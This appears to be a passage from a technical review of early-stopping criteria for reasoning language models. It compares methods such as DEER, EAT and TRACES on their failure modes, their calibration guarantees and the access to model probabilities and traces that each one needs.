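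### How far the audit's settings matter

Nguyen and colleagues adapted several methods, and their changes probably lowered the results for DEER and CoDE-Stop. Their version of DEER probes at "wait" and "but", capitalised or not, instead of only at "Wait". Because "but" is a common word, there are many more chances to pass the threshold too soon. Their listed settings also lack the end-of-thinking condition that the released DEER code adds for the over-confident Qwen3 models. That condition improved accuracy in tests by Xiang and colleagues. The newer Qwen3.5 models may be over-confident too, which would fit their large losses in the table.

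The audit changed CoDE-Stop more, setting its degeneration limit at 1.0 everywhere instead of scaling it to the model and the benchmark. This version therefore ended every trace at its first unstable checkpoint. Its accuracy of 0.601 with gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence of how the method performs as designed, but it does show the effect of applying one limit to all questions.

In their audit, Nguyen and colleagues allowed probes of 100 tokens for code instead of 20 and lowered the thresholds by 1%, because the first 20 tokens of a program tend to be imports and a function header. They also assumed that storing and reloading the KV cache adds no overhead, and they didn't measure latency, so their results don't show how much time or energy any method saves.

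EAT was not among the ten methods. EntroCut is the most similar method in the audit, but it requires low entropy (below 0.20 nats), while EAT requires steady entropy, so EntroCut's results can't substitute for a test of EAT.

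## When do confidence and entropy stop a model in the wrong place?

Average accuracy and token counts don't show how a stopping rule fails. On a question the model can't solve, the signal may never meet the rule's condition, so the model reasons until it reaches its limit. On other questions, the model becomes confident too early, or the rule stops it after it has abandoned the right answer. Even when the rule stops the reasoning at the right time, the model may continue reasoning in its reply.

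### Questions the model cannot solve

EAT ends a trace when the entropy after a forced end-of-thinking token becomes steady, meaning its variance drops below a threshold. On many GPQA-Diamond questions, this never happens. In examples from Wang and colleagues, Pass@1 stays low however long the model reasons, the entropy keeps fluctuating, and the model uses its whole budget of 10,000 tokens on a wrong answer. EAT's gain on GPQA-Diamond therefore depended on leaving out unsolved questions. Wang and colleagues kept only those whose Pass@1 had reached 0.8 by the end of the trace, a filter that an operator can't apply without the correct answers.

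A looser threshold ends more of these traces but also cuts off some that would have succeeded. When Hosseini and colleagues ran EAT on all of GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-14B, reasoning got 25% shorter and accuracy fell from 65.2% to 58.3%.

DEER has a similar gap, which CoDE-Stop fills by abandoning unstable traces.

### A second threshold for giving up

In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang and colleagues add a lower threshold to the usual upper one. The software stops with an answer when the signal (DEER's confidence, for example) reaches the upper threshold. When the signal falls to the lower threshold, it gives up on the question. If the lower threshold were constant, it would catch only traces whose confidence drops, so they make it rise as the model uses tokens:

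λ₋ = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω − sB)))

Here ω is the number of tokens so far and B the budget. The threshold rises from about l to about u, c sets how steeply it rises, and s sets the midpoint as a share of the budget. With B = 10,000, l = 0, u = 0.95, c = 0.001 and s = 0.5, it takes these values:

| Tokens so far | 2,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

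A trace whose confidence stays at 0.60 would end after about 5,500 tokens. To continue, the model has to become more confident on schedule.

The operator doesn't set these parameters by hand. The software chooses them using calibration questions with known answers, and it measures two kinds of loss:

- The **false-positive loss** is 1 if the trace exits through the upper threshold with a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise.
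- The **false-negative loss** applies when the software gives up. It is the share of the checkpoints from that point to the end at which a forced answer would have been correct. If the software gives up at the fifth of ten checkpoints and the model would have been right at the last three, the loss is 3/6.

The operator states the highest average loss that is acceptable, called the risk target. For each candidate setting, the software computes the average loss on the calibration questions and adds a safety margin:

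margin = √(ln(1/p) / (2n))

where n is the number of questions and p the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. It rejects any setting whose total exceeds the target, and from the rest it picks the one that wastes the fewest reasoning steps. With 50 questions and p = 0.1, the margin is 0.15, so a target of 20% requires a measured loss below 5%. With 1,000 questions, the margin is only 0.03.

### What the guarantee covers

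The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − p, the true average loss over many questions is within the target. It does not bound the loss on any single question. The false-positive loss includes every wrong answer at a confident exit, whether or not further reasoning would have corrected it. It excludes wrong answers from traces that never reach the upper threshold.

Giving up can also raise the share of wrong answers among those the user receives. Suppose 100 questions all exit through the upper threshold, 20 of them with wrong answers. If a badly fitted lower threshold removes 40 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, 16 of the remaining 56 are wrong, or 29%. Yet the loss, measured over all 100 questions, falls from 20% to 16%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate among the answers users receive can exceed the target, though they expect this only when live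 questions differ drastically from the calibration set.

The guarantee requires that live questions resemble the calibration questions and that the loss change in only one direction as a threshold moves. The margin is also valid only for a single setting fixed in advance, but the software searches many settings. Wang and colleagues describe a stricter margin that accounts for the search but did not use it.

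In practice, the simple margin kept the test loss below the target across 40 random splits of AIME problems, each using 50 problems to calibrate Qwen3-8B and the rest to test it. Without the margin, the loss exceeded the target in many splits, especially for the lower threshold. Calibrating on mathematics and testing on science, or the reverse, also kept the loss within the target. Calibrating on short traces and testing on long ones worked less well for the lower threshold, whose shape depends on the length of the reasoning.

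The savings depend on how many questions the model cannot solve. Wang and colleagues mixed AIME and GPQA questions so that Qwen3-8B could solve three quarters, half or one quarter of them with the full budget. When most questions were solvable, the upper threshold gave nearly all the savings. In the other two mixes, many traces never reached it and used the full budget, and adding the lower threshold cut tokens at similar accuracy. Traces on solvable questions mostly stopped at the upper threshold, and those on unsolvable questions mostly stopped at the lower one.

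*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies risk control after the model has answered. Its method, Tail-CRC, lets the model answer under a hard token budget, then uses the probabilities of the answer tokens to decide whether to submit the answer. This limits the rate of wrong submissions but doesn't choose where a trace ends.

### Stopping before the answer is ready

A high threshold protects accuracy better on some kinds of question than on others. Hosseini and colleagues ran DEER on Qwen3-14B with the same settings on two benchmarks, and it cut the reasoning by about 55% on both. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points on GSM8K's school arithmetic and by 9.2 points on GPQA-Diamond.

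In their audit of ten methods on shared traces, Nguyen and colleagues sorted failed exits into three types:

- **Exit too early:** the method stops before the model has a reliable answer.
- **Collapse:** the method passes a point where the answer was correct, and further reasoning leads to a wrong answer from which the model doesn't recover.
- **Noisy:** the forced answer switches between right and wrong at least ten times within 32 consecutive exit points.

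Most methods failed mainly by exiting too early on both models in the audit, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B. Early exits were especially common for CoDE-Stop, DynaSoR, and two methods that train a predictor of when to stop, TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration. The audit's overly strict limit probably explains much of this for CoDE-Stop. DEER and EntroCut had smaller shares of early exits. Collapsing and noisy traces were rarer, but methods often failed on them.

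Nguyen and colleagues also examined 40 traces in detail, with GPT-6 Astra drafting the annotations and people checking them. In eight of the 12 traces that exited too early, the right result, or an equivalent one, first appeared only near the exit point examined. Waiting slightly longer might have corrected these, but a stricter threshold also delays exits on easy questions.

### Right answers that further reasoning loses

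A stopping rule can also stop a model too late. Wang and colleagues found that on some GPQA-Diamond questions, Pass@1 starts fairly high and declines as the model reasons. On these questions, EAT either never settles or settles after the best stopping point. They conclude that a fixed budget would be better than EAT on these questions and on unsolvable ones.

To measure how often correct answers are lost, Nguyen and colleagues took each correct answer that a method gave at its exit and looked at the answers other methods gave later in the same trace. The continuation-error rate is the average share of those later answers that were wrong, in percent:

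| Benchmark | Gemma 4 E4B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 9.63 | 0.83 | 3.97 | 3.99 | 1.40 |
| MATH-500 | 5.22 | 3.62 | 2.94 | 3.74 | 1.57 |
| GSM8K | 6.76 | 1.36 | 5.66 | 7.80 | 1.60 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 19.46 | 13.33 | 6.10 | 5.95 | 17.34 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11.08 | 6.00 | 11.83 | 6.88 | 13.06 |
| LiveCodeBench | 8.60 | 9.66 | 9.26 | 8.28 | 17.90 |
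| TruthfulQA | 12.48 | 10.05 | 16.87 | 12.96 | 13.11 |
| HaluEval | 3.13 | 6.57 | 6.80 | 4.97 | 20.59 |

The rates are mostly low on mathematics and higher elsewhere, with a maximum of 20.59%. They overstate the harm of further reasoning because each answer is a random sample. If a model has a 50% chance of being right at every point in a trace, on average half of the answers after a correct one will be wrong, even though further reasoning has not changed the model's accuracy.

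A second experiment separates real declines from this noise. Nguyen and colleagues chose exit points at random and sampled eight answers at each. For every trace, they measured the drop in accuracy from each earlier point to each later one, counted rises as zero, and averaged over all pairs. If three successive points gave 4, 8 and 6 correct answers out of 8, the only drop would be 25 percentage points, from the second to the third, and the average over the three pairs would be 8.3 points. To estimate the drop that chance alone would produce, they fitted success rates that never decrease and simulated answers from them.

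The observed drops were larger than the simulated ones by 1.169 percentage points on average, and by 3.56 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. So some declines are real, but the average effect is small, and accuracy still rose overall with more reasoning. The experiment covered only some models and questions, because one trace could require up to 512 answers.

In one TruthfulQA example, gpt-oss-20b first concluded that options A and B were both correct. It then considered a possible exception for trade secrets and settled on B alone. The accuracy of its forced answers fell and did not recover.

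The written reasoning often does not show such a change. In the noisy traces that Nguyen and colleagues read, the written answer stayed the same during 23 of 56 switches between right and wrong answers. In 7 of 14 collapsing traces, the written answer also stayed the same while the model's forced answers got worse. A rule that waits for the written answer to stop changing would miss these cases.

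### Code and other long outputs

Confidence measured over a short probe is misleading when the probe covers only the boilerplate at the start of a program. Nguyen and colleagues compared two solutions to a LiveCodeBench problem about the minimum cost of cutting a cake, and the token scores varied only after the first 20 tokens. A 20-token probe would therefore give a high confidence score before the model had worked out the algorithm.

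Their longer probe of 100 tokens reaches some of the program's logic, but the boilerplate still raises the average. Suppose that 30 of the tokens are boilerplate, each with a probability of 1, and the other 70 have a geometric mean probability of 0.92. The geometric mean of the whole probe is then 0.943, which passes the audit's lowered DEER threshold for code of 0.9405, although the 70 informative tokens alone would not.

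EAT suffers more from the same weakness because it uses only one token. Wang and colleagues note that generating longer samples after the end-of-thinking token would take a lot of compute. They also raise the option of asking a small model whether the reasoning is sufficient and reading the probability of its reply.

In their test of tool calls, they added an opening bracket after the end-of-thinking token, so that the next token would begin the function name. This moved the measurement to the position where the model chose between functions. A program has no single position like that, because its correctness depends on many choices throughout the text.

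### Reasoning that resumes after the exit

Even a well-chosen exit saves little if the model keeps reasoning in its reply. To estimate how often this happens, Nguyen and colleagues searched the replies for thinking tokens and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". With Qwen3.5-4B, they found these signs in nearly 50% of replies after early exits, and the rate stayed substantial for much of the trace and rose again towards the end. With Gemma 4 E4B, the rate peaked at about 20% for early exits and was almost zero for late ones. With gpt-oss-20b, it was almost zero at every exit point.

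Word matching is a crude test of whether a model has resumed reasoning, because a reply can contain "actually" without any new reasoning, and a model can resume without using any of the listed words. Koh and colleagues' September 2026 study instead counted second end-of-thinking tokens. A second token is less likely to appear by accident, but counting it misses replies in which the model resumes reasoning and never emits that token. The two sets of rates therefore aren't directly comparable.

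Koh and colleagues found that replies with a second token were typically more than twice as long as the others, and more than ten times as long with QwQ-32B and DynaSoR.

They strengthened the model's attention to the inserted token by adding a constant to that token's score before the softmax, in every layer and attention head. The default constant of 2 multiplies the token's weight relative to any other token by about 7. For the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, they used 4, which multiplies that weight by about 55.

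The next table gives the token savings from DEER, calculated from its average token counts over five benchmarks without the probes. The first column counts only the reasoning, and the next two also count the reply. The last column gives the change in accuracy from the stronger attention.

| Model | Reasoning saved | Total saved | Total saved with stronger attention | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
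| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 26% | 19% | 26% | +5.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 22% | 4% | 16% | +1.8 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 32% | 26% | 28% | −0.3 points |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 9% | 11% | −2.1 points |

For the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, longer replies cancelled most of what DEER had saved. Strengthening attention to the inserted token recovered much of the saving and cut the rate of second tokens from 16.3% to 3.8%. Strengthening attention to the start-of-thinking token or to the token ten places before the exit did not clearly help. With QwQ-32B, the rate fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. That model wrote a second token in 60% of cases even when it skipped reasoning entirely, so Koh and colleagues attribute its behaviour mainly to a pattern learned in training.

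Reasoning that resumes after an early exit is sometimes useful. On the 99 MATH-500 questions where the distilled 14-billion-parameter model had written a second token, stronger attention lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%, or 12 fewer correct answers. On the other 401 questions, it added 13 correct answers. Koh and colleagues explain that the continued reasoning partly compensates for an exit that came too soon, so suppressing it reveals the harm from stopping early. This means some of DEER's measured accuracy comes from reasoning it was supposed to have stopped.

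Simpler changes to the text worked about as well. With the same model, inserting a second end-of-thinking token right after the first reduced the rate of later ones to 4.4%. Putting a phrase that announces the answer before the inserted token reduced it to 0.1%, shortened the average reply from 1,252 tokens to 444, and raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.6%. Forbidding the model to write another end-of-thinking token lengthened replies to 2,189 tokens and lowered accuracy to 69.4%, because the model kept reasoning with no way to close it.

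### Right answers with less support

A model can also answer correctly from a trace that doesn't justify the answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested DEER, EntroCut, TERMINATOR and DTSR-1, which asks the model to rate whether its reasoning is sufficient, with four models on four benchmarks. They had another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score how well each trace supported its final answer, from 10 to 100. Among correct answers, the average score was lower than after full reasoning in 63 of the 64 comparisons.

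DEER lost between 3.6 and 27 points, and its largest losses were on TruthfulQA with Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. TERMINATOR lost 73 points on TruthfulQA with Qwen3.5-4B, which suggests that it often stopped before the model had done much reasoning.

Some of this loss comes directly from shortening the trace. The text cut by an early exit often consists of checks, and a judge may reasonably give a lower score to a trace with fewer checks even if the remaining derivation is complete. Full reasoning also produced some outputs that scored below 50. Of these, 36% had an insufficient derivation and 49% contradicted the final answer, close to DEER's 39% and 54%.

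The scores also depend on a single judge model, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that it assesses only the visible text. A model can therefore score high without having reached its answer by the steps it wrote, or score low because it computed the answer without writing the steps down.

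## What access to the model does each criterion need?

DEER and EAT read the model's output probabilities, and EAT can even take them from a different model. Belkhiter and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that both methods rely on the model's internals and need white-box models, whose internal computation is open to the user. They present TRACES, their text-based method, partly as a way around this restriction. In practice, it matters more that the big commercial providers hide the reasoning trace, which all three methods need.

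### White-box, grey-box and black-box

White-box access covers the weights, the attention scores and the hidden states, which are the vectors each layer computes for each token. Grey-box access covers the output probabilities, or the logits they are computed from, but nothing inside the model. Black-box access covers only the generated text.

Belkhiter and colleagues label DEER and EAT inconsistently. Their main text calls both white-box, while an appendix calls DEER white-box and EAT grey-box. By the definitions above, both are grey-box, because neither formula uses hidden states or attention scores. DEER averages the probabilities of the tokens in a trial answer, and EAT computes the entropy of one next-token distribution. If anything, DEER requires less access, because it uses only one probability per position.

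The white-box label may come from the branch-parallel decoding that Yang and colleagues use to speed up DEER. It changes the attention mask and the position numbers, which requires control over the code that runs the model. Plain DEER pauses the trace to write the trial answer and doesn't need these changes. The remedies that Koh and colleagues tried for reasoning that resumes after an exit also differ in the access they need. Strengthening the attention to the inserted token requires white-box access, but putting a phrase before that token to announce the answer only adds text.

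### Four permissions

The three labels also leave out something a stopping method can't do without. Someone who can read every probability may still have no way to interrupt the model. It is more useful to ask for four permissions separately:

1. to see the raw trace while the model writes it;
2. to read next-token probabilities;
3. to insert text into the trace, such as an end-of-thinking token, and have the model continue from there;
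4. to stop the model in the middle of the trace and, if the signal is not yet good enough, to resume.

The table shows what each method needs from the reasoning model.

| Method | Raw trace | Probabilities | Inserted text | Stop or resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | only its length | none | end-of-thinking token at the exit | stop |
| DEER | yes | the top token at each position of the trial answer | answer prompt at every checkpoint | both |
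| ThinkBrake | yes | the end-of-thinking token and its strongest rival | end-of-thinking token at the exit | stop |
| EAT | yes | the whole vocabulary at one position | end-of-thinking token at every checkpoint | both |
| EAT with a proxy model | yes | none | end-of-thinking token at the exit | stop |
| Counting distinct answers | yes | none | answer prompt at every checkpoint | both |
| TRACES | yes | none | answer prompt at the exit | stop |
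| Classifier on hidden states | yes | hidden states instead | end-of-thinking token at the exit | stop |

TRACES has a black-box signal, which a small classifier computes from the text of each paragraph. But when the signal falls, the software has to halt the model and prompt it for its best current answer, with up to 100 further tokens. To run the method live, Belkhiter and colleagues had to modify the generation function of the software library that ran the model, so that it paused at every paragraph break. For their main experiments, they instead generated complete traces and applied the rule afterwards, using only open models because many closed ones don't return their raw traces. TRACES does spare an operator the second permission and the repeated probes.

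A signal that uses probes can work without token probabilities. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of the trace and tracked when it changed. If the answer was a choice of tool, they compared the names. If it was a search query, they had the model write it out and counted two queries as the same when a separate text encoder gave them a similarity above 0.9. With Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of questions, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. Simple stopping rules saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2%. To apply such a rule to search queries or tool names, an operator needs to be able to read the trace and insert text, but doesn't need probabilities.

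### How much of the distribution each signal reads

Interfaces that return probabilities often return them only for the most likely tokens. For example, a customer in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* shows a working request for the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't write a separate reasoning trace. Whether 20 tokens are enough depends on the stopping signal.

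DEER needs only the first entry at each position, since its formula takes the largest probability there.

ThinkBrake compares the probability of the end-of-thinking token with that of the most probable other token, so both must be on the list. At the default threshold of 0.1, it stops the trace only if the end-of-thinking token is at least 90% as probable as the other token. For such a token to be missing from a list of 20, all 20 listed tokens must be at least as probable. If the most probable has probability p, the 20 add up to at least p + 19p/1.105, or about 18p. That sum can't exceed 1, so the list can cause a missed stop only when p is below about 0.055. With the threshold of 2.5 that Song and colleagues chose for Phi-4-reasoning, the limit on p is 0.39, and a list of 20 could cause missed stops fairly often.

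There may be another obstacle for ThinkBrake. A contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on the same forum, asserts without giving a source that OpenAI's log-probabilities hide special tokens. If that is true, the list would never contain the token ThinkBrake needs, however long it was.

EAT uses the most, because entropy is a sum over every token in the vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues always computed it over all of them. A list of 20 gives 20 terms of that sum. Suppose that the list covers 99% of the probability, that its last entry has a probability of 0.001, and that the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. The remaining 1% lies somewhere among 149,980 tokens, none of them above 0.001. Its contribution to the entropy has a lower and an upper limit:

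- It is smallest if the 1% is as concentrated as it can be, on ten tokens of 0.001 each. The contribution is then 0.01 × ln(1,000), or 0.07 nats.
- It is largest if the 1% is spread evenly. Each token then has a probability of 0.01/149,980, and the contribution is 0.01 × ln(149,980/0.01), or 0.17 nats.

The same calculation for other cases:

| Probability outside the list | Probability of the 20th token | Least missing entropy | Most missing entropy |
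|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.92 | 2.71 |

The error is close to zero when the model gives almost all the probability to one next token, and large when the probability is spread over many tokens. A rule that stops at low entropy, like EntroCut with its limit of 0.20 nats, would therefore see little error at the points where it should stop. In the middle row, however, the missing part of the entropy could by itself be most of the 0.20 nats.

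EAT is more sensitive to what the list leaves out because it waits for the entropy to become steady. If the 20 listed probabilities in the middle row stayed the same from one paragraph to the next, while the missing part of the entropy alternated between 0.07 and 0.17, the true entropy would vary by 0.05 either side of its mean. Its variance would be 0.0025, above the threshold of 0.001, so the rule would keep the model reasoning. But the entropy computed from the list would be constant, so the rule would stop the trace. This is a worst case, and real distributions probably vary much less in their tails. Sharma and Chopra's mean token entropy uses only the top 20 probabilities and worked for most of their models, which is some indirect evidence that short lists are workable. However, their signal is an average over thousands of tokens, while EAT uses the entropy of one token at a time.

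### Signals that do need the internals

Some stopping methods are strictly white-box. Wang and colleagues describe one by Zhang and colleagues, who trained a classifier on a reasoning model's hidden states to predict when the model could stop. Training the classifier requires questions with known answers, and using it requires access to the hidden states while the model runs, which output probabilities cannot replace. A new model needs a new classifier, because its hidden states have different dimensions or encode information differently.

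A classifier that reads hidden states can use information that never reaches the output. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a trained classifier can outperform EAT if it generalises well to new questions. They consider access to hidden states a stronger assumption than access to logits, and the white-box claim does not clearly distinguish the two.

Belkhiter and colleagues draw that distinction themselves when they cite work by Venhoff and colleagues, who sorted reasoning steps into types by training sparse autoencoders (networks that break hidden states down into separate features) on the activations of each step. They correctly call this approach white-box, because it requires full access to the model's internals.

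### Entropy from GPT-4

*HALT-CoT* reports a stopping criterion that doesn't need white-box access. After every reasoning step, the software computes the entropy of the model's predicted answers and stops when it drops below a threshold. The method needs no training and uses only the token probabilities returned with the text, so it can run on GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never released. On GSM8K, GPT-4 kept an accuracy of 92% with 25% less decoding. Across five models and three benchmarks (GSM8K and two sets of common-sense questions), accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of full reasoning, and the models wrote 15–30% fewer tokens.

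The result shows that entropy criteria do not always need access to the model's internals. It is weaker evidence about reasoning models, because GPT-4 writes its working in the visible reply, where the customer receives both the text and the probabilities. The benchmarks are also easy, and stopping early can do little harm when the model answers 92% of the questions correctly.

### Reading the entropy from a second model

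EAT can also work without the reasoning model's probabilities by using an optional second model, the proxy. After each paragraph, the software gives the proxy the question and the trace so far, followed by the end-of-thinking token, and computes the entropy of the proxy's next-token distribution. The stopping rule is unchanged, and the reasoning model still writes the final answer.

The signal is now the proxy's uncertainty about the answer after it reads another model's reasoning. The proxy sees only the text, so this version of EAT, like TRACES, needs only black-box access to the reasoning model to compute its signal.

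Wang and colleagues tested proxies on stored traces from several models. With a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model as the proxy for a distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model, EAT still needed fewer tokens than a fixed budget for the same accuracy. Proxies with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters also worked on traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, so the proxy can be larger than the reasoning model, although a small one is more practical. Wang and colleagues point out that a model with more than 500 billion parameters runs on several machines through a complicated pipeline that is hard to add anything to, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter proxy fits on one consumer graphics card.

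One test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was available only through an API. The text arrived in blocks of about five tokens. After every 20 blocks, or roughly 100 tokens, a local copy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking computed EAT. This took far less time than the next 100 tokens took to arrive, so the monitoring added no delay. For all but one of the problems that Claude could solve, the rule found a stopping point at least 60 seconds before the trace ended, with α at 0.2 and the threshold at 0.001.

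This demonstration used the first eight questions of AIME 2025. Each question cost $20–30 because the team had to generate answers from many partial traces to see whether stopping there would have been safe. It drew only one answer at each point. The exits were also simulated. The software marked the stopping point on a trace that Claude had completed and counted the time remaining after that point as saved. The experiments with Llama were much larger and are better evidence that a proxy's entropy tracks another model's progress.

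A local proxy also avoids the cost of repeated input, because it keeps its own cache and only has to process the new text. That cost would make most attempts to probe a model through an interface impractical. With no KV cache to branch from, the customer has to send the whole text again for each probe. Probing a trace of 10,000 tokens every 100 tokens takes 100 requests averaging about 5,000 tokens each, or 505,000 input tokens in total. In August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so writing the trace would have cost $0.15 and probing it about $1.50. Even if all the repeated text had been billed at the cached input price of $0.30 per million tokens, the probes would have cost as much as the trace. DEER would need fewer requests because it probes only at "Wait".

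A proxy can't replace the forced exit, because the reasoning model itself must still answer after someone else cuts its trace short. With Claude 3.7, the customer could not simply insert the end-of-thinking token. Anthropic's documentation page *Extended thinking*, as of August 2025, rules out starting the reply on the model's behalf while thinking is on, and requires customers who send thinking back to leave it unmodified. A live version would probably have had to break off the response and paste the partial trace into a new request as ordinary text. The experiment doesn't show whether Claude would answer as well from reasoning in its prompt as after a normal exit.

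### Did Claude 3.7 show its trace?

The two papers contradict each other about Claude 3.7. Belkhiter and colleagues say that it, like OpenAI's o3, returns only summaries of its thinking, and give this as a reason to test only open models. Wang and colleagues call it the only black-box model whose interface exposes the full trace.

Wang and colleagues are right about Claude 3.7. Anthropic's August 2025 page states that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking output, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary written by a different model. *Differences in thinking across model versions*, AWS's documentation for its hosted version, makes the same distinction. However, any reasoning that Anthropic's safety systems flagged came back encrypted. The word "only" was probably too strong, since *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news item from the launch of Claude 3.7, reports that Google's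 Gemini Flash Thinking also displayed its reasoning tokens.

Belkhiter and colleagues are right about the models that came after. The experiment with Claude 3.7 depended on a window that has since closed.

### What commercial interfaces return now

Anthropic's current rules are stricter. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting lets customers see the raw chain of thought. The newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty thinking field unless the customer asks for a summary. The response includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer can send back in the next turn but must not alter. Asking the model to write its reasoning in the reply instead may lead to a refusal. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject any request that supplies the start of the reply, and earlier models reject it when thinking is on.

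Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. This interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves their field in the response empty. The page doesn't cover Anthropic's native interface, but that matters little here, because without the trace or the ability to insert text, there is no position at which to read a useful probability.

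OpenAI's models are just as closed. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, reasoning tokens are not visible through the API, though they take up space in the context window and are billed as output. Reasoning can carry over from one request to the next, but only in opaque items, so the customer cannot insert a token into it.

The guide does offer a cap on output length. Under budget forcing, the model still answers when it reaches the limit, but a response from OpenAI that reaches its cap during the reasoning ends there. The customer may then pay for thousands of reasoning tokens without getting an answer. OpenAI recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying these models.

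The evidence on OpenAI's probabilities comes mostly from customers. One customer, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" but did get some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. Another, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reliably got them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after setting the reasoning effort to "none", provided the request did not also demand a fixed output format. These reports are consistent if the interface gives probabilities for ordinary replies but not for replies that follow reasoning. They don't directly cover the GPT-6 series, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject the "none" setting, so this method does not work on OpenAI's newest models.

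There is less evidence for Google's Gemini. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a participant replied to Jiri_Podivin that Gemini did not yet support log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply doesn't cover Google's own interface, and the fact that Gemini Flash Thinking displayed its reasoning openly in early 2025 doesn't establish what the Gemini 4 models return.

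The table compares the two providers whose rules are clear with a model that the operator runs on its own hardware.

| | Raw trace | Probabilities | Inserted text | Control over length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | hidden | probably none | no | effort setting, cap without a forced answer |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | summary or nothing | none in the OpenAI-compatible interface | no | effort setting, cap on total output |
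| Open-weight model on own hardware | yes | all | yes | any rule |

### Who can use these criteria

Providers can use every method in this field because they have all four permissions and access to the model's internals. So can anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss. For both groups, the choice between DEER, EAT, TRACES and a classifier on hidden states depends on accuracy, computation and engineering effort.

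Belkhiter and colleagues cite Ollama, a program for running open models, as an interface that returns only text, but Ollama has been able to return log-probabilities since version 0.12.11, from November 2025. Users of a program that did return only text would still have the model's weights and could load them into other software, such as the library that Wang and colleagues used to compute EAT. A text-only method would let these users keep the same program, but they would still need a way to stop the reasoning early and get an answer.

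Customers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company are in between. OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many providers, reports that most of the models return reasoning tokens, with OpenAI's o-series among the exceptions. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host gpt-oss to return the raw reasoning by default, although OpenAI's own hosted models don't. These customers can therefore usually see the trace. If the host also lets them continue the model's output from text they supply, they can force an exit. They can then use TRACES, a comparison of forced answers, or EAT through a proxy, even if the host returns no probabilities.

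Customers of the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic can't use either white-box or black-box criteria to stop reasoning early and get an answer. A proxy or a step classifier could read at most Claude's summaries, and Wang and colleagues tested only full traces. Even if a summary gave a reliable signal, the customer could not make the model answer from the trace so far. Customers can only choose an effort setting, which Anthropic describes as soft guidance, and a hard cap on tokens, and they must choose both before the model starts reasoning.

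## Do these signals ignore what the trace says, and does reading the text work better?

Besides their claim about white-box access, Belkhiter and colleagues object that DEER and EAT ignore the text of the reasoning trace. Each method reduces the state of the solution to a number that doesn't show whether the model is restating the problem, calculating or checking a result.

### What a single number keeps and loses

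Strictly speaking, confidence and entropy do not ignore what the trace says, because a language model computes every next-token distribution from all the text before it. This is also why EAT can work with a proxy model, which sees only the text. DEER also uses the text directly, since the word "Wait" triggers its probes and each probe produces a trial answer that a person can read.

Entropy does ignore what the trace says. An entropy of 0.69 can come from a model divided between two answers, between two ways of writing one answer, or between answering and reasoning further. If EAT stops a trace too soon, the operator can see that a variance fell below a threshold, but not why. A method that reads the text could give a reason that a person can compare with the trace, such as "the model has checked its result in four of the last six paragraphs."

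Such a reason helps an operator find faults and explain decisions to users, but it doesn't guarantee a better stopping point. A probe can also detect changes that don't show in the text, as Nguyen and colleagues found in their noisy traces.

### How TRACES classifies a trace

TRACES sorts the paragraphs of a trace by their role and stops the model when checking begins to outweigh setting up the problem. Belkhiter and colleagues prepared it in three stages:

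1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described 6,897 paragraphs from two models' traces in its own words. The team merged its labels by hand into 13 step types, such as problem restatement, definition recall, formula substitution, exploration, verification and final conclusion.
2. GPT-4o-mini assigned one of these types to every paragraph in a larger set of traces. The team compared the paragraphs before and after the point where a forced answer was first correct. Problem restatement and definition recall were more common before it, and the team calls them constructive. Verification and final conclusion were more common after it, and the team calls them evaluative.
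3. GPT-4o-mini takes almost a second per paragraph, so the team used its labels to train BERT, a much smaller text model with 110 million parameters. This classifier doesn't predict the 13 types. It sorts paragraphs into constructive, evaluative and other.

While the model reasons, the software classifies each finished paragraph, which takes 0.01–0.02 seconds, and updates a ratio:

R = C / (C + E)

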